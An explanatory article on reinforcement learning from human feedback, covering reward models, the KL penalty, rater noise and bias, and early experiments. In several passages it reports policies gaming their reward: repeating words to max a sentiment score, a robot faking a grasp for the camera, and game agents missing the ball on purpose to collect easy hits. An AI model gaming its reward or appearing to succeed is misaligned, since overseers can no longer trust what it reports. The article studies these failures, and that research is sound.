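# What reinforcement learning from human feedback requires of the outputs people rate

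## How people's ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and say which is better, and training makes outputs like the preferred ones more likely. The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but would struggle to define one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do backflips without writing a formula for a good backflip. They used 900 such judgements, which took less than an hour. RLHF became widely known in late 2022 through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with it. It remains one of several stages in turning a raw language model into an assistant.

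### From one pick to a trained model

The process starts from a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. A base model continues a text and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which went through RLHF and other later training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

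Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. People write or choose good answers, and the model trains to imitate them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). After this step, the model answers in roughly the right form, so people have something to rate.

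In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man wants tips for a first date at the beach the next day. One model's summary mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and includes his questions about what to bring and what to do. Another model's summary mentions that this is his first ever date, that they will cycle there the next day, and that he is nervous and excited. Suppose a rater (a person paid or asked to judge outputs; many papers say "labeler" or "annotator") reads the post and picks the summary about the first ever date. The researchers' standard was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who cannot see it, and the pick is reasonable by that standard. This choice is a comparison, and it does not include the rater's reasons or any corrections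 to the summaries.

A single comparison teaches a model very little, so Stiennon and colleagues gathered more than 64,000 of them to train a reward model, which predicts the output that raters would prefer. They built it by adding a final layer to the fine-tuned model that outputs a single score for a summary. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two of them predicts how likely a rater is to pick one summary over the other. Because only the gaps matter, the zero point is arbitrary, and the team set it so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero.

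In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for producing outputs from prompts. The policy writes a summary of a new post, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained their policies for 2 million of these rounds but had at most 60,000 human ratings for training the reward model. Paying people to rate 2 million outputs would have cost too much, so the reward model scores them instead. Mistakes in the ratings matter a great deal because the reward model learns to give high scores to whatever the raters favoured, deliberately or not, even in outputs that no person reads.

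Developers can repeat the cycle: raters compare outputs from the improved policy, the new comparisons update the reward model, and the policy trains again.

### What the training maximises

The policy does not train on the reward model's score alone. For a prompt x and an answer y, Ziegler and colleagues used this reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes answer y to prompt x, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have written it. For ρ, Ziegler's team used a model that had not been trained on ratings or example answers for the task, while the Stiennon and Ouyang teams used their supervised fine-tuned models. The developers choose β, which sets the weight of the second part.

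That second part is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the starting model. If the two models give an answer the same probability, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and there is no penalty. If the policy has become a hundred times as likely to write the answer, the logarithm is about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the value that Ziegler's team used for summaries of news articles, the answer loses 0.46 points. That is nearly half a standard deviation, because the team had scaled the scores so that the starting model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1. An answer that has become less likely gets a small increase in score. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which equals the average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers.

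The effect of β is easiest to see in the policy that would maximise this reward exactly:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The best possible policy multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by a factor that grows with the answer's score. If two answers are equally likely under the starting model and their scores are one point apart, this policy writes the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. An answer with zero probability under the starting model keeps zero probability whatever its score. So in the ideal case, RLHF shifts probability among answers the starting model could already produce, which is one reason the quality of that model matters.

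The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing into one stock answer. It also keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind that raters have judged, which matters because a reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike anything in its training data. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, rewarding it with the score from a program that estimates how positive a piece of text is. The policy reached an average score equivalent to 99.97% positive by writing strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

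In their experiments on style, the penalty was part of the task. Raters judged whether a continuation was happy or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

A coding bug in the same project showed the separate effects of the formula's two parts. It flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy trained towards what raters liked least. That alone would normally have produced nonsense, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to mark down sexually explicit text, and while the researchers slept, the policy came to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent.

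### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Ziegler and colleagues tried asking people to mark answers out of ten instead of choosing the better one, but gave it up because people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently on an absolute scale. Two good raters would often use the scale differently, so the researchers had to convert one person's marks into another's. Marks could bunch at values such as 7 and 8, so a rater could give those marks without much thought and still pass the quality checks. Marks also drifted during training as raters got used to the changing outputs.

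A harsh rater and a generous one can still agree about which of two answers is better. Tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful for training as numerical scores. Christiano and colleagues also found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On simulated robots, a reward model trained on comparisons did much better than one trained on scores, even though a program, not a person, supplied perfectly accurate scores. They thought this was probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the exact numbers were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

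Later measurements in other fields mostly agree. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared the two methods on expert judgements of aesthetic quality. When experts gave scores from 1 to 5, their personal averages ran from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert used the extreme scores 10% of the time and another 81%. When the experts compared pairs instead, their individual rankings correlated more closely with the group's. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.92, up from 0.71 to 0.87, which is a real but not enormous gain. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found higher agreement for comparisons, but with only eight participants. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that people agreed more when they ranked translations side by side than when they marked the errors in each separately. None of the three studied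 chatbot answers.

Lambert describes training on relative rankings as now common practice, with scores often kept as extra information. Raters sometimes compare more than two answers at once. Ziegler's team showed raters four answers and asked for the best, so that they read each prompt only once for several answers. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

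A simple choice between two answers doesn't record how much better the preferred answer is, or whether it is any good. As Lambert points out, it may just be the less incorrect of the two.

### What a pick depends on

A pick can enter the training data whether or not the rater had a good reason for it. For the data to teach the model anything worthwhile, three conditions have to hold. The rater must understand the outputs. The outputs must differ in a way that the rater can perceive. And the difference that the rater perceives must track the quality that the developers want. One invented prompt is enough to show how each of them can fail: "Which city is further west, Reno or Los Angeles?" (The answer is Reno, by about a degree and a half of longitude.)

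A rater cannot judge between two answers that make no sense, such as "west the Angeles of which Tuesday were the the" and "Los Los further, her 1987 city by said" from a weak model. A rater who is required to choose will still pick one, perhaps the shorter string or the one on the left, and the reward model will train on that choice. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark a pair as impossible to compare and left those pairs out of the data. Even so, with human ratings, their system never got past the first level of the Atari game Qbert, and they suspected that the short clips of play were too confusing for people to evaluate.

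An improved model might return "Reno is further west than Los Angeles" and "Reno lies further west than Los Angeles". Both are clear and correct, so the rater's choice between them is arbitrary. Such pairs are common because both answers usually come from the same model. Ziegler and colleagues reported considerable disagreement even among people who understood the task in the same way and were trying to be consistent, particularly when outputs were similar. Raters can also miss important differences. Two long computer programs may look identical to someone skimming them, even though a one-character difference makes one of them fail.

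In the last pair, one answer reads, "Los Angeles. It sits on the Pacific coast, while Reno is inland in Nevada, so Los Angeles is clearly further west." The other reads, "I think it's Reno, though only slightly, because the coast of California slants to the south-east. You may want to check a map." The rater understands both answers and can easily tell them apart. The wrong answer sounds confident and gives a tidy reason that fits most people's mental map, while the correct answer, Reno, sounds unsure. A rater who does not check will probably pick Los Angeles, as will many later raters. Random picks between near-identical answers tend to cancel out as ratings accumulate, but these picks consistently favor the confident mistake, so collecting more of them only trains the reward model to favor it more strongly.

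## What a comparison must tell the reward model

To turn the gap between two scores into a probability, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With r as an output's score, it is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives two outputs the same score, it predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. The predicted chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring output is 73% when the scores differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2. Christiano and colleagues likened this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

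To fit the scores to the raters' actual picks, training minimises a loss, which for each comparison is:

loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in score, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Suppose the reward model scores A two points above B. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.13, and training widens the gap slightly. If the rater picks B, the loss is 2.13, and training narrows the gap about seven times as strongly. Over many ratings, these adjustments balance when the model's predicted probability that a rater will pick A matches the share of raters who do. If 73% of them pick A, the gap settles at 1 point.

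When two outputs are equally incoherent, raters' picks split evenly in the long run and the gap between the outputs' scores settles at 0. The same happens with two equally good answers, or with two answers of very different quality in a language the raters can't read. The even split doesn't show which case occurred, and it gives the policy no direction for improvement.

A comparison with only a few ratings can mislead the reward model. If raters have no preference between two outputs, ten ratings will split 5–5 only about a quarter of the time. A 6–4 split gives a reward gap of 0.4, the same as a real 60% preference would. Many datasets have a single rating per pair, so one output always wins 1–0. The reward model can still learn from such data because it pools evidence across thousands of pairs with features in common, but pooling helps only if raters have some preference.

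### Ties and "can't tell"

Christiano's raters could also call two clips equally good. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, so the loss was lowest when the reward model gave both clips the same score. If raters had to choose between equally good clips, they might pick at random, and their votes would split evenly only on average, whereas a tie records the even split in one rating. Ties helped the reward model as long as they were not too common. An "unable to compare" answer added nothing to the loss.

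A tie is a judgement about the outputs, while "unable to compare" means only that the rater could not reach one. Some rating schemes merge the two. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a scheme in which the middle of the scale covers both "approximately equal" and "unsure", so a rater who finds two proofs equally elegant and a rater who cannot follow them would give the same rating.

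The rest of that scale records how much better one output is. When training Llama 2, Meta's developers tried requiring a larger score gap for stronger preferences, with an extra margin of 3 for "significantly better" and none for "negligibly better". HelpSteer2's developers instead multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3. Others treated the grades as probabilities, such as 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest. All these developers picked their numbers by hand, but Afsharrad and colleagues have the reward model learn the boundaries between grades from the data, including a band around zero for the middle answer. On new pairs, its predictions came within one grade of the rater's about 85% of the time.

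### When some answers are random

Raters get tired, hurry or click the wrong button. Suppose a share λ of the ratings is random, and careful raters would pick A with probability p. The share of picks for A is then:

observed preference = (1 − λ)p + λ/2

If careful raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and half of all ratings are random, A wins only 55% of the time. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also treat each rating as either a careful judgement or a coin flip. They expect unmonitored raters to drift towards coin flips, which take less effort, and cite several datasets in which more than 20% of the preference labels are noisy.

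If a fraction λ of answers are random, A's expected lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − λ. The chance error in an observed share falls only with the square root of the number of ratings, so detecting the smaller lead as reliably takes 1/(1 − λ)² times as many ratings. That is 1.23 times as many when 10% of answers are random, and 4 times as many when half are.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same factor for the quality of the trained policy as well as for the measurement of a preference. They found that if a share ε of the labels is reversed, training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, a factor that becomes infinite at ε = 50%. A random answer is wrong half the time, so ε = λ/2 and the two formulas agree. Their guarantee applies to a training method that corrects for the error rate, which they assume the developers know.

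Christiano and colleagues built random answers into the model by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answered at random, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9 times the Bradley–Terry value plus 0.05. They did so because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is, whereas under the plain formula the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between the two clips' scores grows. At a gap of 10, the formula gives the worse clip a 1 in 22,000 chance of winning, so one careless click would add 10 to the loss and change both scores sharply. With the extra term, the predicted chance never falls below 5%, the loss from one click never exceeds 3, and at a gap that wide the click hardly moves the scores. The term keeps a few slips on easy pairs from distorting everything else, but it doesn't recover the information that random answers destroy.

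### The price of a small difference

Slight preferences take many ratings to detect, even when every rater is careful. The table gives the number of ratings needed to distinguish a real preference from random choice, using a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a preference that exists.

| True preference | No random answers | 10% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|
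| 75% | 29 | 36 | 120 |
| 60% | 194 | 240 | 780 |
| 55% | 780 | 970 | 3,100 |

Preferences of 75%, 60% and 55% correspond to score gaps of about 1.1, 0.4 and 0.2. Halving a preference's lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. If half the answers are random, a 60% preference shows up as 55%, so detecting it takes as many comparisons as detecting a 55% preference among careful raters.

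The reward model learns from many pairs together, so no single pair needs 780 ratings. The counts are more useful when applied to a quality that many outputs share. If answers that cite a source beat answers that don't 55% of the time, developers need about 780 pairs that differ in this way to distinguish the pattern from chance.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that accuracy depends on the size of the score gaps and on connectivity, which is roughly how well the comparisons link the outputs to one another. They tested this on 16 artificial items with known scores. In one version, they kept the items in the same order but spaced the scores evenly, so that no two were very close. A model trained on the evenly spaced scores ranked pairs much more accurately when data was scarce, but its advantage shrank as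 the data grew. When they squeezed all the scores together, choosing better-connected comparisons no longer helped, because the gaps were too small to learn from.

The pattern was less clear on real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, one of the four. Training on UltraFeedback gave the widest gaps and the best accuracy, 82%, though matching the test data also gave it an advantage. The best-connected dataset, SHP, came second at 78%.

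Random answers from raters do more harm when the outputs differ only slightly. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) simulated the ranking of 10 items from 100 comparisons and replaced some outcomes with coin tosses. The ranking met its accuracy target with up to 40% coin tosses when the other comparisons were clear, but missed it at every share when they were very noisy.

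### Raters can reward only what they see

The reward model can learn about a quality from a comparison only if one output has it and the other doesn't. If the quality never appears, collecting more comparisons won't help, and if it is rare, many comparisons are needed. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a good quality and raters prefer that answer 75% of the time. Only about one random pair in 500 includes one answer with the quality and one without it, so collecting the 29 useful ratings takes about 14,500 comparisons.

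*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) formalises this. In the paper's model, the best estimate for an output that no comparison includes stays at the average, however many other outputs raters compare. That is too strict for real reward models, because the paper's model treats the quality of each output as independent of every other. A real reward model that has learned to favour cited sources in answers about history will probably favour them in answers about medicine too, but it still has to learn this from pairs in which only one answer cites a source. The guarantee that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove requires, similarly, that the starting model's outputs vary in every feature the policy could use.

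This is a good reason to repeat the cycle of rating and training. Once the policy shows the quality in one answer in ten, nearly one pair in five is useful, and 29 useful ratings take about 160 comparisons. At the start, supervised fine-tuning on example answers can also make a rare quality common enough to rate.

### Errors that lean one way

The mistakes so far have been random errors, but the raters' preference for the confident answer about Los Angeles is a systematic error, which leans the same way each time. A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) shows the difference. Each artificial output has 20 features, and its true score is a weighted sum of them. The simulation imitates random error by adding a new random number to every comparison. It imitates a biased judge by changing the weights once and using the altered weights for every comparison.

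A reward model trained on biased raters' choices learns their bias. The loss can't prevent this, because it measures only how well the model's scores predict the choices, and scores that include the bias predict them best. Suppose raters add half a point to any answer that sounds confident. The best fit is then the true score plus half a point for confidence, and more data only makes the estimate of that half point more precise.

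In the Reno and Los Angeles example, suppose 45% of raters pick the correct but hesitant answer and 55% pick the confident mistake. After 100 ratings, the correct answer still has a majority by chance about 13% of the time, but after 10,000 it practically never does. Taking a majority vote among several raters also makes the mistake more likely to win, because the raters share the same bias.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about the state raters are in when they judge. That state's effects could be hard to spot because they may appear only on certain kinds of prompt, and raters who work under the same conditions may share them. The paper offers a framework for auditing data, and its evidence comes from other kinds of machine learning, where larger datasets have not reliably stopped models from amplifying bias.

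Error can also persist because people's preferences don't fit the formula. The Bradley–Terry model gives every output one score, so it cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pukdee and colleagues generated artificial preferences that didn't fit the formula. After 131,072 comparisons, the model's predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for preferences that did fit.

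### Experiments with corrupted labels

Researchers can measure the damage from wrong labels by corrupting a dataset on purpose. They usually swap the preferred and rejected outputs in a fixed share of pairs chosen at random, train on the result, and test on clean data, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes.

Randomly reversing labels does harm when the amount of data is fixed. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with a separate program scoring the reviews from 0 to 1. RLHF reached an average score of 0.99 with clean labels and 0.78 with 40% of the labels reversed. A loss corrected for the error rate raised the latter to 0.94. By the formula, 40% reversal multiplies the data needed by 25, so this task probably had more data than it needed. *Adaptive Margin RLHF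 via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reversed labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. The trained model's estimates of preference strength got worse as the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 30% and then to 50%, where the labels carry no information.

More data can make up for this kind of error. Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Each small model then picked the answer it rated best from up to 8,192, and the large model scored the pick. In a second version, the researchers drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them, mostly on close pairs. Quality kept rising with more data in both versions at a similar, slow pace, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate,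 if nothing else mattered, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would make the gain about 40% larger.

The results are very different when errors follow a pattern. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) chose which labels to reverse from features of each pair, such as the lengths of the two answers, so whole kinds of pair were mislabelled while others stayed correct. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy without a separate reward model. The table shows the results on HH_Golden, a dialogue dataset in which the better answer is usually obvious. Accuracy is how often the trained model favoured the right answer on clean test pairs, and the win rate is how often an AI judge preferred its answers to those of the supervised fine-tuned model.

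| Labels reversed | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

A model that learned the corrupted pattern perfectly would get about 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of clean pairs right, and the measured accuracies are close to that. The model seems to have learned the errors as if they were preferences. If the reversals had been random, at the same rates, most labels would still be right for every kind of pair, and enough data would bring accuracy back up.

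The win rates are harder to interpret. With only 10% of labels reversed, the model went from usually beating its starting point to usually losing to it. On UltraFeedback, where the better answer is less obvious, accuracy fell from 68% to 52%, but the win rate fell from 67% to 56% and then recovered to 64%. Larger models also lost accuracy. When Xu and colleagues raised the share of reversed labels on UltraFeedback from 20% to 40%, accuracy fell from 74% to 65% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71% to 62% for Mistral-7B.

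Xu's team also tested a remedy that needs no extra ratings. Their method uses the lengths of the two answers to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong, then gives less weight to the labels it suspects or reverses them. With 40% of the labels reversed, it kept accuracy on HH_Golden at 98.8% and the win rate at 78.6%. The test favored the method, because length was one of the features used to choose which labels to reverse. Developers working with human raters would first have to find out what the errors depend on.

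The starting labels in such experiments also contain errors. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 judge every pair in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used set of human comparisons, four times. They discarded pairs on which its verdicts were evenly split, along with pairs that had an empty answer or two identical ones. They then trained policies with four reward models of similar size, whose accuracy on the cleaned test set ranged from 46% to 78%. The more accurate reward models generally produced better policies, although on requests for help the second most accurate produced a better policy than the most accurate. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a model had flagged as wrong, which were 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a set of summary comparisons. Policies trained on the altered labels improved more than policies trained on the originals, so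 the reversals probably fixed more mistakes than they introduced.

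## How early experiments made weak outputs ratable

An untrained policy gives raters very little to judge. A simulated robot starts by moving at random, and the language models of the late 2010s could write fluent sentences, but their stories and arguments soon became incoherent. Researchers testing learning from ratings in those years had to find some part of the output that people could judge and design the task around it.

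### One or two seconds of video

Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs of a robot or a game. Christiano and colleagues instead showed raters pairs of 1- to 2-second clips from runs, and each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds on average. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as similar earlier work on whole runs, using less than ten times as much human time.

The team chose the clip length by looking at how long raters took. Raters needed a while just to work out what was happening in very short clips, but for longer clips the rating time rose in proportion to the length. The team picked the shortest clips for which this held. On the robot tasks, they would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results with single frames as with clips.

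Most raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen", judging only what they saw in it, and to use a short guide to what "better" meant in each task. For a hopping robot, it meant moving to the right, with height as the tie-breaker. Raters of Atari clips had to play the game for five minutes first, because a couple of seconds of play often don't show what a game is about. The researchers also removed the penalty for large torques (twisting forces at the joints) from the robot tasks' standard reward, because nobody can see a torque in a video.

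On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons per task were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. Human raters spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each experiment. The team also ran versions in which a program, instead of a person, picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, and on one task they did better. On most of the games, human answers worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. In the driving game Enduro, training on human answers beat ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely passed another car by chance, so it helped that raters rewarded any progress towards passing one. Each human result comes from a single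 run, so small differences mean little.

The backflip had no standard reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the task as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and the flips the robot learned from it were less elegant than the ones it learned from ratings.

Qbert was the clearest failure, and the paper gives confusing clips as a possible reason. Its data offer some support for this. When a program that knew the score labeled clips of the same length, the policy eventually came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. Clip length alone therefore did not make the game unlearnable, but the human raters had only the picture to judge from. The paper also suggests that human results on Atari in general may have been weaker because raters made mistakes, contractors judged differently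 from one another, and an uneven pace of work bunched the ratings around a few situations.

Clips that are easy to compare can still mislead raters. When OpenAI's researchers tried to teach a robot to grasp objects, it learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which only looked like grasping. Raters could tell the clips apart, but they couldn't reliably see whether the robot was grasping the object. The researchers fixed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

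### Which clips to show

To save human time, Christiano's team trained several reward models and showed raters the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, gave a likely reason. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a predicted preference changes fastest when two scores are nearly equal. If a reward model overestimates the gap by half a point, its prediction moves by 12 percentage points when the clips are equally good, but by only about 2 when their scores are really 3 points apart. The models therefore disagree most about clips of nearly equal quality, which people struggle to tell apart. In Mu's tests with human raters, picks matched the true ranking less often as the gap between the clips narrowed.

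They addressed this by making the clips more different. The robot first learns a range of distinct behaviours without any reward. The system then favours pairs of clips whose behaviours should differ in quality, as well as pairs for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain. This beat older methods in most of the team's simulations, in which a program labelled near-ties at random.

Researchers have not settled how long a clip should be. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) found in *SP3O* that both very short and very long clips could hurt training. They also point out that the formula Christiano's team used, which adds up the reward at each moment of a clip, does not always match people's preferences. Suppose one robot moves towards its goal and another moves away, with the same average distance from it. Both clips can get the same total, but a person will prefer the robot that is approaching.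 The instruction to judge only what happens in the clip discouraged raters from predicting what the robot would do next, though people seem to do so anyway.

### When neither clip shows anything good

In some games, a beginner almost never does anything worth rewarding. Montezuma's Revenge gives points so rarely that many pairs of clips contain no reward, and the only sensible answer is a tie. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added demonstrations partly because a policy that explores only at random visits too few kinds of situation to learn much from a rater's choices. They also wanted to make better use of people's time, because a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and a rater giving about 750 answers an hour supplies only a few hundred bits.

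An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each of nine games. The policy learned to imitate this play before anyone rated its behavior, so raters saw clips from a policy that could already make some progress in the games. Supervised fine-tuning likewise gives a language model some ability at its task before people rate its outputs.

Without demonstrations, the policy made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, even with 6,800 comparisons. On Qbert, demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons worked better than 6,800 comparisons alone. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, but they made performance worse in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly. In Private Eye, training on comparisons made the imitating policy worse unless the team added automatic comparisons, which counted a clip of the expert as better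 than a clip of the early policy. These automatic comparisons require no rating time, and the two clips nearly always differ in quality.

Most of these runs used a program as the rater. With human raters, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes, which made little difference except in Montezuma's Revenge. Raters also rewarded the wrong things. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and then making an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive. Raters could easily see a hit or a death in 1.7 seconds of play, but usually not good strategy.

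Ibarz's team also trained a reward model on human ratings of Qbert. It missed fine differences within short clips, such as whether the character had covered one tile or two, but it followed the game's score well over longer stretches. With demonstrations to start from, human ratings worked about as well as the program's ratings. Short clips of Qbert do seem hard to judge closely, but learning from people was still possible.

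### People in place of language models

Christiano had wanted to move on to language almost at once. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls building a prototype in mid-2017 with Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI. It used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory, because transformers, the design behind today's language models, were not yet available. The prototype "didn't look promising enough to scale up". He doesn't say whether this was because the text was too poor to rate, so the prototype is weak evidence about ratability. He had planned to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, and later judged that timeline too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

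Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, wanted to go beyond simple ratings to debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. No model of the time could hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge. They were most uncertain about whether a human judge would favor an honest debater over a skilled liar, which might depend on human biases that never show up in video games or toy problems. Experiments with people could begin to answer that question before better models existed.

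A useful test of debate needs a question with a known answer, a plausible false answer, debaters who know more than the judge, and a few facts that the judge can check. In one prototype, two debaters saw a photo of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. One told the truth and the other lied. They could draw rectangles on the hidden image to support their claims, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. In informal play, the honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller areas until one pixel settled it. But a judge could also identify the liar by asking each side to list as many details as possible in 15 seconds, since people find it hard to lie that quickly. An AI system might not have that difficulty, so the result might not carry over to AI debaters.

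Irving and Askell also had experts debate theoretical computer science questions with laypeople as judges. In the first debate, even the layperson who had been present throughout picked the liar, because they had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never noticed. Irving and Askell fixed this in a second debate by letting a judge ask questions along the way.

Language models have since made stand-ins unnecessary. ESSEC Metalab, a research centre at a French business school, notes that any social scientist now has access to AI debaters good enough for these experiments.

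### One sentence, judged for its style

Irving's team finished its first experiment with real language models in 2019. Lambert sees many striking similarities between its methods and modern RLHF, although the tasks and the models' abilities differed. Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and first trained it further on books. For the simpler tasks, the model continued a short book excerpt for 24 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 18 words. Raters chose the happiest of four continuations or, in another version, the most vividly descriptive.

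To make these continuations easier to rate, the team lowered the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely words, to 0.7. This makes a token that was 100 times as likely as another about 720 times as likely, so odd choices are rarer. The team also showed raters only continuations that had a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens, and cut the text there. During training, a continuation without such a full stop got a fixed score of −1. The team called the full stop a crude stand-in for the end of a sentence, but using it made rating somewhat easier.

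The KL penalty kept the text coherent, so raters had to think only about style. The team adjusted the penalty's weight during training to hold the divergence from the starting model at about 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for happy text and 6 for descriptive text. Over 24 tokens, 10 nats is about 0.4 per token, so the policy's chosen tokens were typically about 1.5 times as likely as under the starting model, a fairly small change.

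In one excerpt, three people walk up to a senior constable at a police station. In one continuation generated before the model was trained on ratings, a character introduced herself and her friend. In a continuation generated after training, the constable "smiled as he saw them, obviously pleased to see them."

With 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using four times as many comparisons made almost no difference. It also didn't matter whether raters judged only the original model's outputs or saw new ones as the policy improved. Mood is visible in a single sentence, and GPT-2 already wrote some cheerful sentences by chance, so the first batch of outputs contained the examples the reward model needed.

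### Summaries that copied

Summaries were much harder to rate. Raters read up to 500 tokens of a Reddit post or news article and chose the best of four summaries, each up to 75 tokens long. They had to consider whether a summary was accurate, covered the important points and made sense on its own, and often each of the four fell short in a different way. The team collected 60,000 comparisons for each main model. It had to keep collecting them as the policy changed, because a policy trained only on ratings of the original model's summaries often wrote inaccurate ones.

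Raters preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. A simpler method, which used the first three sentences of the source as the summary, beat the trained model on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

The authors themselves checked 30 summaries of each kind for statements that the source did not support. The table lists their counts alongside the figures for copying given in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

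| Model | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, Reddit | New sentences, news | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
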